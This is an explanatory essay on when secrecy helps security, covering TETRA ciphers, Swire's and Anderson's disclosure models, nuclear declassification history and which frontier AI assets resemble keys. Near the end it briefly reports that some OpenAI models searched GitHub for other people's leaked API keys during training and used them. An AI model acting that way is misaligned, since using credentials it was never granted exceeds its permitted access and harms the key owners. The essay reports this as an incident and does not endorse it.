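TETRA gives evidence on both sides. Meijer and colleagues list five vulnerabilities, only two of which could have been found from public documents. The other three became apparent only to someone who had the secret algorithms: the short key in TEA1, a weak method of hiding which radio a message is for, and a flaw in how radios and the network identify each other. Murgatroyd gave Zero Day a different account, saying that all the flaws except the one in TEA1 were in the open part of the standard. If that were true, secrecy would have hidden very little, and more than 25 years of openness would have done little to expose the flaws.

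The two flaws that were publicly visible are serious because they affect every TETRA cipher. Each cipher uses the key and the current time to generate a stream of bits, which the radio combines with the message. If the radio uses the same stream for two messages, an eavesdropper who can guess one of them can read the other. The changing time is supposed to prevent this, but the network broadcasts the time without encrypting it or proving that it is genuine. An attacker with a false base station can therefore turn a radio's clock back and make it repeat an old stream.

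The published standard contained everything needed to notice this, yet apparently no outsider reported it before the Dutch team did. Meijer and colleagues suspect that the ciphers' secrecy discouraged researchers from studying TETRA at all. They also note that attacks were difficult to test because the equipment was hard to obtain.

Even when researchers do examine a design, they may do so too late. WEP, the original encryption scheme for Wi-Fi, became part of a public standard in 1999. It misused the RC4 cipher, which had been public for five years. Researchers soon published an attack that recovered the key from intercepted traffic, and the industry announced a replacement in 2003. By then, millions of devices contained WEP, and it remained the default on most home networks.

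In the competition that produced AES, cryptographers publicly reviewed the designs before governments and companies came to depend on the winner. In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers from any country to propose a new standard cipher. Fifteen designs entered the first round in 1998, all of them public, and the rival teams had good reason to look for faults in one another's work. Analysts found weaknesses in several candidates. NIST reduced the field to five in 1999 and chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, in 2000. It became the official standard in 2001, after more than three years of public attempts to break it.

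ETSI accepted this reasoning when it decided to publish. In a statement in Zero Day, it cited AES as a public cipher that now protects government networks and said that open review lets designers fix flaws before a cipher is widely used.

The first detailed study of TEA3, by Alich and colleagues, found a larger oddity than the one Meijer and colleagues had noticed in one of the cipher's components. Murgatroyd had said that British government cryptographers assured him the earlier oddity was harmless. Gregor Leander, a cryptographer at Ruhr University Bochum and a co-author of the new study, had told Zero Day that the component was badly designed but that his team saw no way to exploit it. The new study found that the part of TEA3 that handles the key splits into two halves, so its pattern repeats after about 2⁴⁰ steps instead of the 2⁸⁰ that the design could have achieved. This would allow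 an attack on about three-quarters of all keys if the time value that TEA3 uses were at least 32 bits long. It is 29 bits long, so this attack fails by only three bits.

Publication has not stopped ETSI from weakening ciphers. TEA7, introduced in 2022, is built on Rijndael and takes a 192-bit key, but a deliberate step at the start cuts the effective length to 56 bits. Buyers of TEA7 radios can look this up, whereas no public document disclosed TEA1's short key to buyers of TEA1 radios.

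## When does hiding a design still help?

TETRA and the MIFARE Classic combined secrecy with weak ciphers, so they are a poor test of what secrecy can add to a strong one. If engineers build a system as well as anyone can and also keep its design secret, attackers have to work out how it functions before they can look for mistakes. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) agree in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that hiding a system can help protect it. They call the idea technically correct but say people err in how they use it.

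Relying on a hidden design is a mistake because owners feel safer than they are and have no protection left once the design becomes known. It is also a mistake to overlook the harm secrecy does. Outsiders who might have reported flaws never see them, and other designers cannot learn from them. Hall and colleagues argue that decades of experience show that these losses weaken systems over time.

Security experts disagree about how often secrecy is worth having as an extra protection. A post from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, argues that obscurity works in many cases, and that people who publish flaws to force a repair often harm the public. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, thinks secrecy helps only in limited circumstances, because nobody can restore a secret once it is lost. Both reject secrecy as the main protection.

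### A pit covered with leaves

Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton White House, tried to work out when it is. In *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (2004), he framed the question as how far Kerckhoffs's assumption generalizes beyond ciphers. His article of that year, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarizes, weighs two effects of disclosure against each other. The examples in this table are only illustrations:

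| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: a street map | Open source: the code of a widely used program |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: the position of a trap | Information sharing: a warning about a new flaw |

How much a hidden feature helps depends on how well it works against someone who doesn't know about it, how many attacks there are, how much attackers learn from each one, and whether they share what they learn. It also depends on whether the defenders can change the feature between attacks.

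Swire's 2001 draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, uses the example of a pit in a garden path, covered with leaves. Suppose the pit stops nine out of ten intruders who do not expect it. It is an excellent defence against a single burglar who comes once. If a hundred burglars come, one a night, and each tells the next what happened, the pit will probably stop only the first, so on average it stops fewer than one in a hundred. But if the owner fills in the pit each morning and digs another in a random place, the pits will stop about ninety of the hundred.

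Hiding a design helps least with mass-market software. Swire imagines a program with twelve ways in. Its designer sets traps on eleven that permanently freeze the program, and keeps the twelfth open for maintenance. A hacker with one copy has an 11 in 12 chance of hitting a trap on the first attempt, but a hacker with twelve copies can try every way in, so they are certain to find the open one and can post it online for everyone else.

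The security researcher Dave Aitel replied, in *Security & Obscurity* (2004), that even one copy is enough, because researchers control the machine it runs on and can return the program to any earlier state. He concluded that comparisons with physical security were worthless. But his objection strengthens Swire's case against hiding things in software that people can run on their own computers. Swire answered that attackers may lack that control when a program runs on somebody else's computer. This difference is real, because the owner can at least limit the number of attempts.

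Some hidden defences still work after many attacks because the attacks don't reveal them. A burglar who falls into a pit knows where it is, but one who walks past a hidden camera may never learn it was there. Swire puts codebreaking in the same class. In the First World War, British intelligence decrypted the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. The British made the leak appear to come from inside the Mexican government, and so could keep reading German messages.

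The model's weak point is that defenders have to guess how much attackers are learning. Shostack (2004) warned in *Swire on Disclosure* that this is harder than Swire had acknowledged and that guessing too low leads to bad decisions, and Swire agreed.

*Security by Obscurity*, a reply on Princeton University's CITP blog, objects that cryptographers never opposed secrecy as such and are only careful about which secrets they rely on. A navy cannot encrypt a troopship, so it has to hide the ship's route. The route is more like a key than like the algorithm CITP compares it to, because few people need to know it and the next ship can take a different one. The same is true of a pit that moves every night. Swire himself observes that when users have separate keys, the attack on each user is a first attack. His model therefore agrees with Kerckhoffs more than its title suggests, since the hidden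 features that do best in it are mostly the ones their owners can change. As CITP points out, a key still has one advantage over a route, because its owner can calculate how hard a random key is to guess.

### Does openness help both sides equally?

Swire's model ranks effects as high or low without measuring them. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, compared them mathematically in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. He started from a standard model of software testing, in which testers find the most obvious bugs first and each later bug takes longer to find. After *t* hours of testing and repair, the program fails at a rate of about *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on the quality of the original code. If *K* is 1, a program tested for 10,000 hours fails about once every 10,000 hours.

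Now suppose that the developer hides the source code, the version of a program that people write and read, and that this makes every bug *λ* times harder to find. Attackers slow down by a factor of *λ*. But testers slow down too, so *t* hours of testing achieve only what *t*/*λ* hours would have achieved before. The two effects cancel:

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{K}{t/\lambda}=\frac{K}{t}$$

Anderson cites an estimate that finding bugs in mature systems takes *λ* times as long without the source code, where *λ* is between 3 and 5. If *λ* is 5, 10,000 hours of testing without the code find as many bugs as 2,000 hours with it. After that testing, a person with the code would find a remaining bug every 2,000 hours. An attacker without the code would need five times as long, or 10,000 hours, the same as for an open program tested for 10,000 hours.

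The closed program is as hard to attack as the open one only while its code stays hidden. If the code leaks, an attacker needs 2,000 hours instead of 10,000, while the open program is as safe as before. This follows from Anderson's model and is a good argument for Kerckhoffs's principle.

Whether a developer gains by giving the code only to its own testers depends on who does most of the testing. Suppose insiders test for 1,000 hours with the code and outsiders test for 100,000 hours without it. With *λ* at 5, an attacker needs 105,000 hours to find a flaw, compared with 101,000 if everyone had the code, so secrecy adds only 4%. If the outsiders also test for just 1,000 hours, the attacker needs 6,000 hours instead of 2,000. Anderson expects the first case for large commercial products, because tens of thousands of outside testers soon do more testing than a few dozen employees. The second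 case is closer to the position of an agency like the NSA, which had enough experts of its own to review Skipjack.

Anderson did not claim that open and closed systems are equally secure in practice. His proof assumes that bugs are numerous and independent, that people find them at random, and that developers fix them at once. He listed many ways in which these assumptions fail:

- **Slow repairs.** Customers put off installing fixes that might break something. When Anderson was writing, most attacks over networks used flaws for which a fix already existed.
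- **Related bugs.** Banks had used special processors to protect cash-machine PINs for some 20 years, and few outsiders had paid attention to them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.
- **Motivation.** In the early 1990s, Sky TV encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek*. Students in Germany had no legal way to watch it, so they put considerable energy into breaking the encryption.
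- **Embarrassment.** Anderson's group had dealt with vendors who kept quiet about bugs and sent out fixes only after television publicity or similar pressure.

Slow repairs are a reason for secrecy, at least for a while, but the wish to avoid embarrassment is a reason to distrust it. Anderson roughly compared Windows with the open-source system Linux. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users, so it should have had far more testing and been 10 to 20 times as reliable. Instead, each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year. He inferred that Linux had better code or more effective testers. But counts of reported flaws are a crude measure of security, and he called for better data.

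### Flaws that nobody has fixed yet

Kerckhoffs's principle concerns systems that can stay safe after the enemy has read the plans. It gives no guidance when the enemy wants the plans themselves, because a secret key cannot stop someone who has the plans from building a copy. Barry Fitzgerald, one of the critics Swire was answering in 2004, pointed out that a government hides the design of its Trident missiles to stop enemies from building their own.

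An unpatched software flaw may let an attacker bypass the keys altogether, so changing them doesn't help. Until a fix exists, the only protection is that few people know about the flaw. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares flaws that were fully disclosed to the public with flaws that their finders disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure made attacks more likely to begin, and made them spread faster and reach more targets.

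Rescorla (2004), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, questioned whether searching for flaws does any good. His data were compatible with people finding flaws in a program at a constant rate for years, as if the supply hardly shrank. Anderson gives an extreme example of how this could happen, in which a program has a million bugs that would each take a billion hours to find. An attacker can use any of them, and finding one takes about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, or 0.1% of them, and will almost certainly miss the one the attacker uses. Publishing a fix then barely improves the repaired copies and shows attackers how to break into the unrepaired ones.

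Keeping a flaw secret also has risks. Hall and colleagues stress that the danger comes from the flaw itself, which someone else can still find. Vendors may also do nothing without a deadline, and Anderson recalls one that spent its whole grace period arguing over which department was to blame. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer privately and publishes after a delay. The delay cannot last long once the fix is ready because, as Swire noted, thousands or millions of people may have to install it, and some of them will tell the attackers.

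In October 2026 this process came under unusual strain because of flaws in PHP, an open-source programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026) recounts in *PHP had a rough week for security* that two serious flaws had been in the language for more than a decade. Researchers found several worrying bugs in 2024, but the bugs stayed unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 researchers at the security company Calif, with some help from AI, developed working attacks and told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language. Ferreira (2026) reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a small team of maintainers had by then known about the problem for two years.

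The foundation released the fixes on 21 October, but technical details had already leaked (Recorded Future, *PHP2Shell Exploitation*, 2026). Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October and says mass activity began shortly after the release. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. Website operators spent the day finding out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and how to check that it was installed (InfoQ, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*, 2026). Kerner's *PHP2Shell explained* (2026) describes mass patching worldwide.

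The damage seems to have been smaller than people feared, at least at first. The title of SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* indicates that attackers exploited the flaws, but not on a mass scale. Whittaker wrote on 30 October that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacks, but on 4 November Ferreira described a new attack that was ravaging servers.

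The secrecy before the release is easy to defend because it gave the maintainers time to prepare a fix, even though the secrecy ended four days early. The two years of inaction are harder to defend, because the bugs seemed harmless only on the grounds that nobody knew how to exploit them, and attackers can become more skilled while the code stays the same.

### What AI changes

AI contributed to that change in skill. Whittaker credits the PHP attacks to both new researchers and AI, so we can't tell from this case how much each contributed. But the case suggests that developers can no longer safely set aside a bug just because today's experts see no way to exploit it.

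Swire's draft described a practical benefit of obscurity that AI is likely to reduce. Many attackers in 2001 were "script kiddies", novices who followed instructions they did not understand. If step 23 failed, they were stuck, even when an expert could have solved the problem easily. Swire therefore thought that developers often had time to prepare a fix before knowledge of an attack spread. A novice who can ask an AI system what went wrong at step 23 is less likely to be stuck, and software agents can try many attacks with little effort and pass on what they learn. All the conditions that make hiding ineffective in Swire's model become more common.

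In Anderson's terms, AI that is good at reverse engineering reduces *λ*. Suppose it makes a program without source code as easy to examine as one with it, so that *λ* falls from 5 to 1. In the long run this makes no difference, because testers benefit as much as attackers. In the short run it hurts the owner of a closed program. The program has had only 2,000 hours of effective testing, and an attacker who used to need 10,000 hours now needs 2,000. AI may also speed up the search for bugs in open programs, but these do not have the same backlog of undiscovered bugs. Owners of closed programs can reduce that backlog by using the new tools before attackers do.

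Hardware designs will probably stay secret for longer, because someone still has to obtain a card or radio and get the data out of its chip. AI can help mainly with the analysis that follows.

Public ciphers will also face harder tests, because anyone can use an AI system to look for mathematical weaknesses in them. Trying every 128-bit key remains infeasible, so the risk is a flaw in the design. A drawback of sharing one public standard is that a flaw in a cipher as common as AES would affect a large part of the world's communications at once, and replacing it everywhere would take years. Still, a secret cipher probably wouldn't be safer, since anyone who extracted it could use the same tools, and fewer people would have checked it beforehand.

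AI might also help defenders make hidden features more like keys. Swire suggested that developers sell software in fifty or even five million slightly different versions, so that an attack on one version would fail on others. The variations could introduce bugs and conflicts with other programs. The idea could become more practical if AI makes the variations easy to write and test.

### Openness about AI systems

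Hall and colleagues focus more on how much the public should know about AI systems than on protecting those systems from theft. They draw three lessons from computer security. AI systems are too complex to specify completely, so developers should state clearly what a system does *not* guarantee, as security engineers do when they list the threats a product cannot withstand. Developers should also welcome outside scrutiny, but many prominent AI tools have terms of service that prohibit or discourage the research needed to find flaws. And because people often cannot opt out of decisions made with AI, for example in policing or welfare, they need institutions that check these systems on their behalf.

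The second lesson has the most support from the history of ciphers, where outsiders found weaknesses that owners had missed or concealed. It also requires less than full publication. Researchers can test a system for flaws if its owner gives them access and a safe way to report what they find.

Hall and colleagues discuss several limits to the comparison with security. If a developer reveals the measure it uses to train or judge a system, people may learn to game that measure, which makes the system less useful. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security. Disclosure is also more complicated when a model has memorized private data, because the developer, the owner of the data and the people it describes may all have a claim to know, and their interests may conflict.

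On misuse, they compare AI with encrypted messaging, which criminals use but which also protects journalists and dissidents. They call the comparison limited and say that fears of AI threatening human existence have no equivalent in security. They also mention a suggestion that biosecurity may be a better comparison, because its vulnerabilities are similarly hard to fix. Coordinated disclosure depends on a fix arriving, so if none is coming, there is no obvious date to publish.

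The hardest part of applying Kerckhoffs's principle to frontier AI is the training data. In most security systems, engineers can separate the design from the private data that passes through it, and publish the design without the data. But much of a trained model's behaviour comes from its data, so an outsider who sees only the untrained design learns little about what the model will do. Publishing the data could expose private information, and even releasing part of the weights or letting outsiders query the model carries some risk of revealing it.

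## How have governments reduced what they must keep secret?

Kerckhoffs wrote about ciphers, but security engineers have since applied his principle much more widely. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls it "open design" and makes it one of eight principles for protecting data on computers, where a password can serve as the key. Like Kerckhoffs, Saltzer and Schroeder thought it unrealistic to keep a widely distributed system secret. They added that sceptical users can check an open mechanism for themselves.

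Bruce Schneier, like Petitcolas, has argued that every secret is a potential point of failure. He adds that secrecy makes a system brittle, so that it may collapse all at once when a secret gets out. *Internet Shield* (Schneier, 2003) describes a flaw in the locks of buildings where each office key opens one door and the janitor's master key opens them all. Anyone with an office key and access to its lock can make a master key. Locksmiths knew this for more than a century but did not tell the public, and then a researcher at AT&T published it. Some people objected that publication would help burglars, and it may have. But the secrecy had also kept building owners from choosing other locks, and once it ended, they could not fix the flaw by changing a single key.

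Governments have the same problem on a larger scale, since they can classify whole fields of research. The United States has tried several times to reduce what it keeps secret, beginning with information about the atomic bomb.

### What the Smyth Report left out

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, treated all information about atomic energy as secret from the start. In *Security Classification of Information*, Quist counts the bombing of Hiroshima as the first declassification and the bombing of Nagasaki, which revealed that plutonium could be used in a weapon, as the second. The third came two or three days later, when the government released the Smyth Report, the physicist Henry Smyth's official history of the project.

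Smyth wanted scientists and engineers to be able to explain the bomb to their fellow citizens, who would have to decide what to do about it. The officials responsible for secrecy also wanted a report. Smyth later recalled them arguing that too many people had been involved for complete secrecy to be possible, and that an extensive official account would limit what anyone else could disclose. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, warned in the foreword that anyone who disclosed more without permission would face severe penalties. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) adds that Groves wanted more scientists named in the report, because people who felt cheated of credit might give away secrets while claiming it.

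Smyth and Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser to Groves, wrote the rules for what the report could include. A piece of information had to pass all three of these tests:

- **Value.** It was important for understanding the project as a whole, or it was of real scientific interest and likely to help American scientists.
- **Existing knowledge.** Competent scientists generally knew it already, or they could work it out from what they knew and the fact that the project had succeeded.
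- **Danger.** It had no real bearing on making bombs, or 15 competent scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

The last test is how hard it would be for someone else to rediscover the secret. The report included basic nuclear physics but left out the design work on the bomb itself, the metallurgy of plutonium and much of the chemistry. Groves excluded the metallurgy and chemistry on the grounds that an average scientist could hardly do such work without materials that were unavailable. The report has only two paragraphs on Hanford, the plutonium production site, which had used a fifth of the project's resources.

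In November 1945 Groves asked Tolman to draft a broader policy. Tolman's committee of seven scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, did not believe that concealing scientific information could help national security in the long term. It saw good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but thought such control would weaken the country disastrously in perhaps twenty years. The committee sorted the project's topics into those to release at once, those to consider releasing, and those to keep secret. It considered making "information that cannot be kept secret" a ground for release, but decided against it.

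By the end of 1946, the Manhattan Project had declassified about 500 documents. In 1947, reviewers under the new Atomic Energy Commission examined about 1,200 more and recommended releasing over 1,000.

### The Nth Country Experiment

The design of the bomb remained secret. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the United States, began an experiment to find out how much protection that secrecy gave. In the experiment, the "Nth country" was an imaginary small nation that wanted ten or twenty bombs.

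The laboratory recruited physicists who had just finished their doctorates and knew almost nothing about weapons. It asked them to design a credible nuclear explosive with a "militarily significant yield", using only unclassified literature. David Dobson had studied beta decay, David Pipkorn solid-state physics and Robert Selden liquid helium.

*Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) describes the precautions. The physicists worked inside the laboratory's fence but could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint by looking surprised. They could ask for experiments and calculations, which the staff had to base on open information. The staff were not to volunteer anything, even when the physicists were going wrong.

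Dobson and Pipkorn started half-time in May 1964, and Selden joined full-time in March 1965. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) puts the total effort at three person-years over two and a half years, with much of it spent writing reports. The physicists had chosen the harder of the two known approaches because it was more challenging, and they believed they could have finished the easier one much sooner.

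Nobody built the device. In April 1967 the laboratory's experts assessed how it would have performed and told the designers the result. The experiment's success is unclassified, though the details are still secret.

Three person-years is well below the limit in Smyth and Tolman's last test, which allowed 15 scientists one year. The comparison is rough, because the physicists had a weapons laboratory to do calculations for them, and the Smyth Report excluded bomb construction. Unlike the designers of the first bomb, the physicists also knew that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of published work on explosives, shock waves and reactors. The experiment therefore shows that by the mid-1960s a few able physicists who had never seen a secret document could work out a basic design, but it doesn't show that secrecy was useless in 1945.

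One weakness of the experiment is that Dobson and Selden worked inside a weapons laboratory. They kept a careful list of possible leaks. In one case, a colleague began telling Dobson about thermonuclear weapons, and Dobson cut him off and left. None of the leaks they describe seems large enough to explain the result.

### From secret designs to guarded material

The experiment deliberately left out the problem of making fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium whose atoms split in the explosion. Frank listed this first of the two problems facing a nation that seeks a small stockpile of nuclear weapons. A physicist can memorize or copy a design, but fissile material has to be produced in large industrial plants that are hard to hide.

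Theft of material is also easier to detect than theft of information, because a spy can copy a blueprint without removing it. Inspectors can check for missing plutonium by comparing the amount in store with the amount in the records, although measurement errors at large plants can conceal small losses.

Governments understood this well before 1964. In 1946 a committee advising the US State Department proposed that an international authority control uranium mining and the production of fissile material. The plan failed, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also relies on controlling material. It requires member states without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

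Fissile material is like a key in that a government can concentrate its guards on a limited number of places. It is not a key in Kerckhoffs's sense, because its owner cannot make stolen material useless by replacing it, and stolen plutonium stays usable for thousands of years. The nearest counterpart to fissile material in AI is computing hardware.

Design secrecy can still delay a weapons programme and keep it from building more advanced weapons, but it is no longer the main barrier to a first bomb. The Nth Country physicists saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon without testing, though they admitted that further study might change their minds, as it had with fission weapons. A paper design also does not cover manufacturing. For a group that has stolen fissile material, not knowing how to use it is one of the few remaining obstacles.

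### High fences around narrow areas

By the early 1980s, US officials worried that the Soviet Union was gaining militarily from American research, and some wanted to restrict scientific communication. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study by a panel under Dale Corson, a nuclear physicist and former president of Cornell University. The panel's report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (National Academies, 1982), found that serious technology transfer was under way but that universities contributed little to it. Officials showed the panel no documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused a critical loss. The significant losses came mostly through other routes, including legal equipment purchases, spying and illegal trade.

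The panel recommended no restrictions at all on university research unless the technology met every one of four criteria:

1. It is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
2. It has identifiable direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
3. Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
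4. The United States is the only source of the information, or any other source is a friendly country with equally secure controls.

Research on monoclonal antibodies failed the test because the panel saw no way for it to bring a significant military advance. Aerodynamics failed despite its obvious military importance, because the field was mature and changed slowly. Under these criteria, secrecy is a way to gain time, which is most useful where a short lead matters. The fourth criterion also reflects the fact that a government cannot keep a secret if other holders are careless with it.

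If a project met all four conditions, the government could classify it. For the few cases where classification seemed excessive, the panel accepted milder limits in the research contract. The government could exclude citizens of certain countries from the project, and it could ask to see papers 60 days before publication but could not order changes.

The criteria include production techniques because the panel considered know-how more sensitive than published science. Know-how here means the practical steps, or "recipe", for turning a scientific principle into a working product. People usually learn it by working beside those who have it rather than from documents or short conversations, so the panel worried much more about visitors who spent a long time inside a research team than about those who glanced at the equipment.

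The panel wanted the United States to rely mainly on "security by accomplishment", staying ahead by inventing faster. Openness would help because critics would find errors sooner and researchers could build on one another's work. As an example, the panel said the free spread of information about the transistor in the early 1950s had given the American electronics and computer industries an extraordinary boost. This strategy depends on being better than the rival at turning new science into products, and the panel believed the United States was. A country without that advantage would have less reason to accept the risk of openness.

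The panel called for drastic cuts to the government's existing list of militarily critical technologies. The list ran to about 700 pages, and part of it was classified, so some of the people who were supposed to follow it could not read it.

A second review dealt with nuclear secrets. In December 1993 Hazel O'Leary, the secretary of energy, announced an initiative to open up her department, which had inherited the secrets of the Manhattan Project. The National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995) advised the department to build "high fences around narrow areas". Its *Summary of Recommendations* explains that this meant very strict security around a few sharply defined subjects and little or no classification for less sensitive ones. The committee also wanted people to have to justify keeping information secret, whereas previously they had to justify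 releasing it.

### How far officials followed the advice

The military had trouble with the Corson panel's criteria. In July 1984 Physics Today quoted Leo Young of the Defense Department, who called them "excellent conceptually but impractical" because they left too much to the discretion of contract officers. Corson had told Congress in May that agencies were extending the middle category to more and more subjects. If that continued, he said, the only workable system might be to make research either completely open or classified.

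Official policy came close to that. In September 1985 President Reagan issued *NSDD 189*, a directive which said that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security required control, the government was to classify the research. The Congressional Research Service (2003) notes that export rules also exempt fundamental research, but that a project loses the exemption if the government reviews its results for sensitive information before publication. The mild review that the panel had proposed could therefore bring a project under the export rules, which the panel had not wanted applied in such cases.

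The Energy Department started its own review of nuclear secrets in March 1995, and in February 1996 it published a notice, *Fundamental Classification Policy Review*, inviting public comment on a draft. Congress was more cautious, and in 1998 it ordered agencies to check historical records page by page for nuclear secrets before releasing them, unless the records were highly unlikely to contain any.

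More recent rules focus on the people and institutions involved in research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies*, these rules generally apply to work that researchers would normally publish. The Association of American Universities describes a 2025 defence law that bars the defence department from funding universities that conduct fundamental research with certain listed institutions. This fits the panel's view that know-how travels with people, but a ban on partners can cover harmless subjects as well as sensitive ones. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) still says that protection must not unduly slow innovation.

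### Five steps and an objection

No government has followed a single procedure throughout, but these cases suggest one:

1. **List the secrets.** Tolman's committee began with a list of topics covering all the main activities of the Manhattan Project.
2. **Ask what the loss of each would allow.** This includes how soon a rival could discover the same thing unaided.
3. **Replace secrecy where possible.** A password can take the place of a hidden mechanism, and guards around fissile material can do much of the work that people once expected from a secret design.
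4. **Release the rest.** The 1995 review would have required anyone who objected to explain why.
5. **Guard the remainder more strictly.** Officials can use the staff and money they save on minor secrets.

The order matters because nobody can take back a release. If officials publish a design before they have secured the material, they give up one barrier without strengthening another. Lowering fences saves money, so it is also easy to neglect the fifth step, which requires spending money to raise them.

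The main objection to this method is that pieces of information that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. In January 1987, Physics Today reported that officials were worried about information "taken in aggregate". The Nth Country Experiment supports their concern, because its physicists designed a bomb entirely from public sources, and their design then became secret by law. Tolman's committee had responded to the same danger in 1945 by recommending that reviewers receive only the parts of its declassification guide that they needed, because the complete guide gave an overall picture of the project.

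Reviewers cannot check every combination of facts, because thirty facts can be combined in more than a billion ways. They also cannot keep every potentially useful fact secret, because almost any fact about physics or engineering could be part of something dangerous. Trying to do so would produce another 700-page list. The Corson panel recommended removing components of sensitive devices from the list if the components themselves were not sensitive.

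A better reply is to treat a dangerous combination as a secret itself and put it on the list at the first step. The laboratory did this when it classified the Nth Country design but left the textbooks in the library. Officials can also guard the piece a rival would find hardest to obtain. If a rival needs ten pieces and can easily get nine, hiding the tenth protects the whole combination, while hiding any other achieves little. This works only if officials know roughly what their rivals already have. When they don't, they have some reason to delay a release, but the delay should have an end date, or the list will start growing again.

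## Which parts of a frontier AI system resemble a key?

Reducing secrecy starts with a list of secrets. The developer of a frontier AI system, meaning one of the most capable models of its time and everything that supports it, has at least eight kinds of asset to consider:

- **Weights:** the numbers a model learns in training. With them and enough hardware, anyone can run the model.
- **Methods:** the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build or run.
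- **Training data:** the text, images, recordings and worked examples from which a model learns.
- **Source code:** the programs that engineers write to train models, run them and build products around them.
- **Computing hardware:** the specialized chips that train and run models, and the data centres that house them.
- **System prompts:** standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user types anything.
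- **Safeguards:** training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, filters on what goes in and out, and systems for detecting abuse.
- **Access credentials:** passwords, login devices and API keys, which are strings of characters that let one program use another company's service.

### Five tests of a key

The history of ciphers and state secrets suggests five tests of how closely something resembles a key. The list combines ideas from several people, none of whom proposed all five tests.

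1. **Few people need it in readable form.** Kerckhoffs rejected the army's code dictionary because too many officers had to carry it. The words "in readable form" matter because a computer can use a secret without showing it to the people who run the computer.
2. **Nobody can rebuild it from public knowledge.** Smyth and Tolman asked how soon competent scientists could rediscover a fact about the bomb. Competence does not help anyone rediscover a random key.
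3. **Its owner can replace it after exposure.** Correspondents can agree on a new key, but the owners of TEA1 radio networks had no quick way to replace the cipher.
4. **Using it does not reveal it.** Swire's covered pit fails this test after one burglar, but his hidden camera passes.
5. **Without it, the rest gives an adversary little.** This is Kerckhoffs's principle itself.

AI researchers had already adopted part of this list. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues advised in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that if a defence for an AI model depends on a secret, the secret should be easy to replace and impossible for attackers to extract by querying the system.

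Size is not one of the tests, because a secret's small size can help either its owner or a thief. Kerckhoffs wanted a key small enough to memorize. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), treats smallness as a weakness, since one person can memorize a small secret or let it slip at a party. Both views make sense. An owner can accept the risk of a small key because a stolen one is easy to change, but if nobody can change a secret, its small size only makes it easier to steal.

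In this table, "yes" means that the part behaves like a key:

| Part | Few people need to read it | Hard to rebuild | Replaceable | Stays hidden in use | Rest is of little use without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Possibly | Yes | No | Mostly | Partly |
| Methods | No | Varies | No | Varies | Partly |
| Training data | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Source code | No | Partly | Slowly | Only on the owner's servers | No |
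| Computing hardware | Not applicable | Yes | Only access to rented chips | Yes | Mostly |
| System prompts | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Safeguards | No | Partly | Slowly | Rarely | No |
| Access credentials | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, until someone copies the rest |

The weights resemble a key in that a few people might be able to guard them, though a stolen copy keeps working. Methods are less like a key because researchers have to know them to use them.

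Access credentials do well throughout because they are keys in the ordinary sense. A company can generate a random credential, give it to one person or program, and cancel it within minutes. People still handle them badly. *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that some of OpenAI's models looked for other people's API keys on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and used what they found. Cancelling an exposed credential stops further access but doesn't recover files that somebody has already copied, so credentials protect the other seven parts only until a thief gets past them once.

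### Computing hardware

Nobody can copy a chip like a file, and very few companies can make the most advanced ones. Hardware also makes most other stolen assets useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to carry it out. For these reasons, governments control chips much as they control fissile material.

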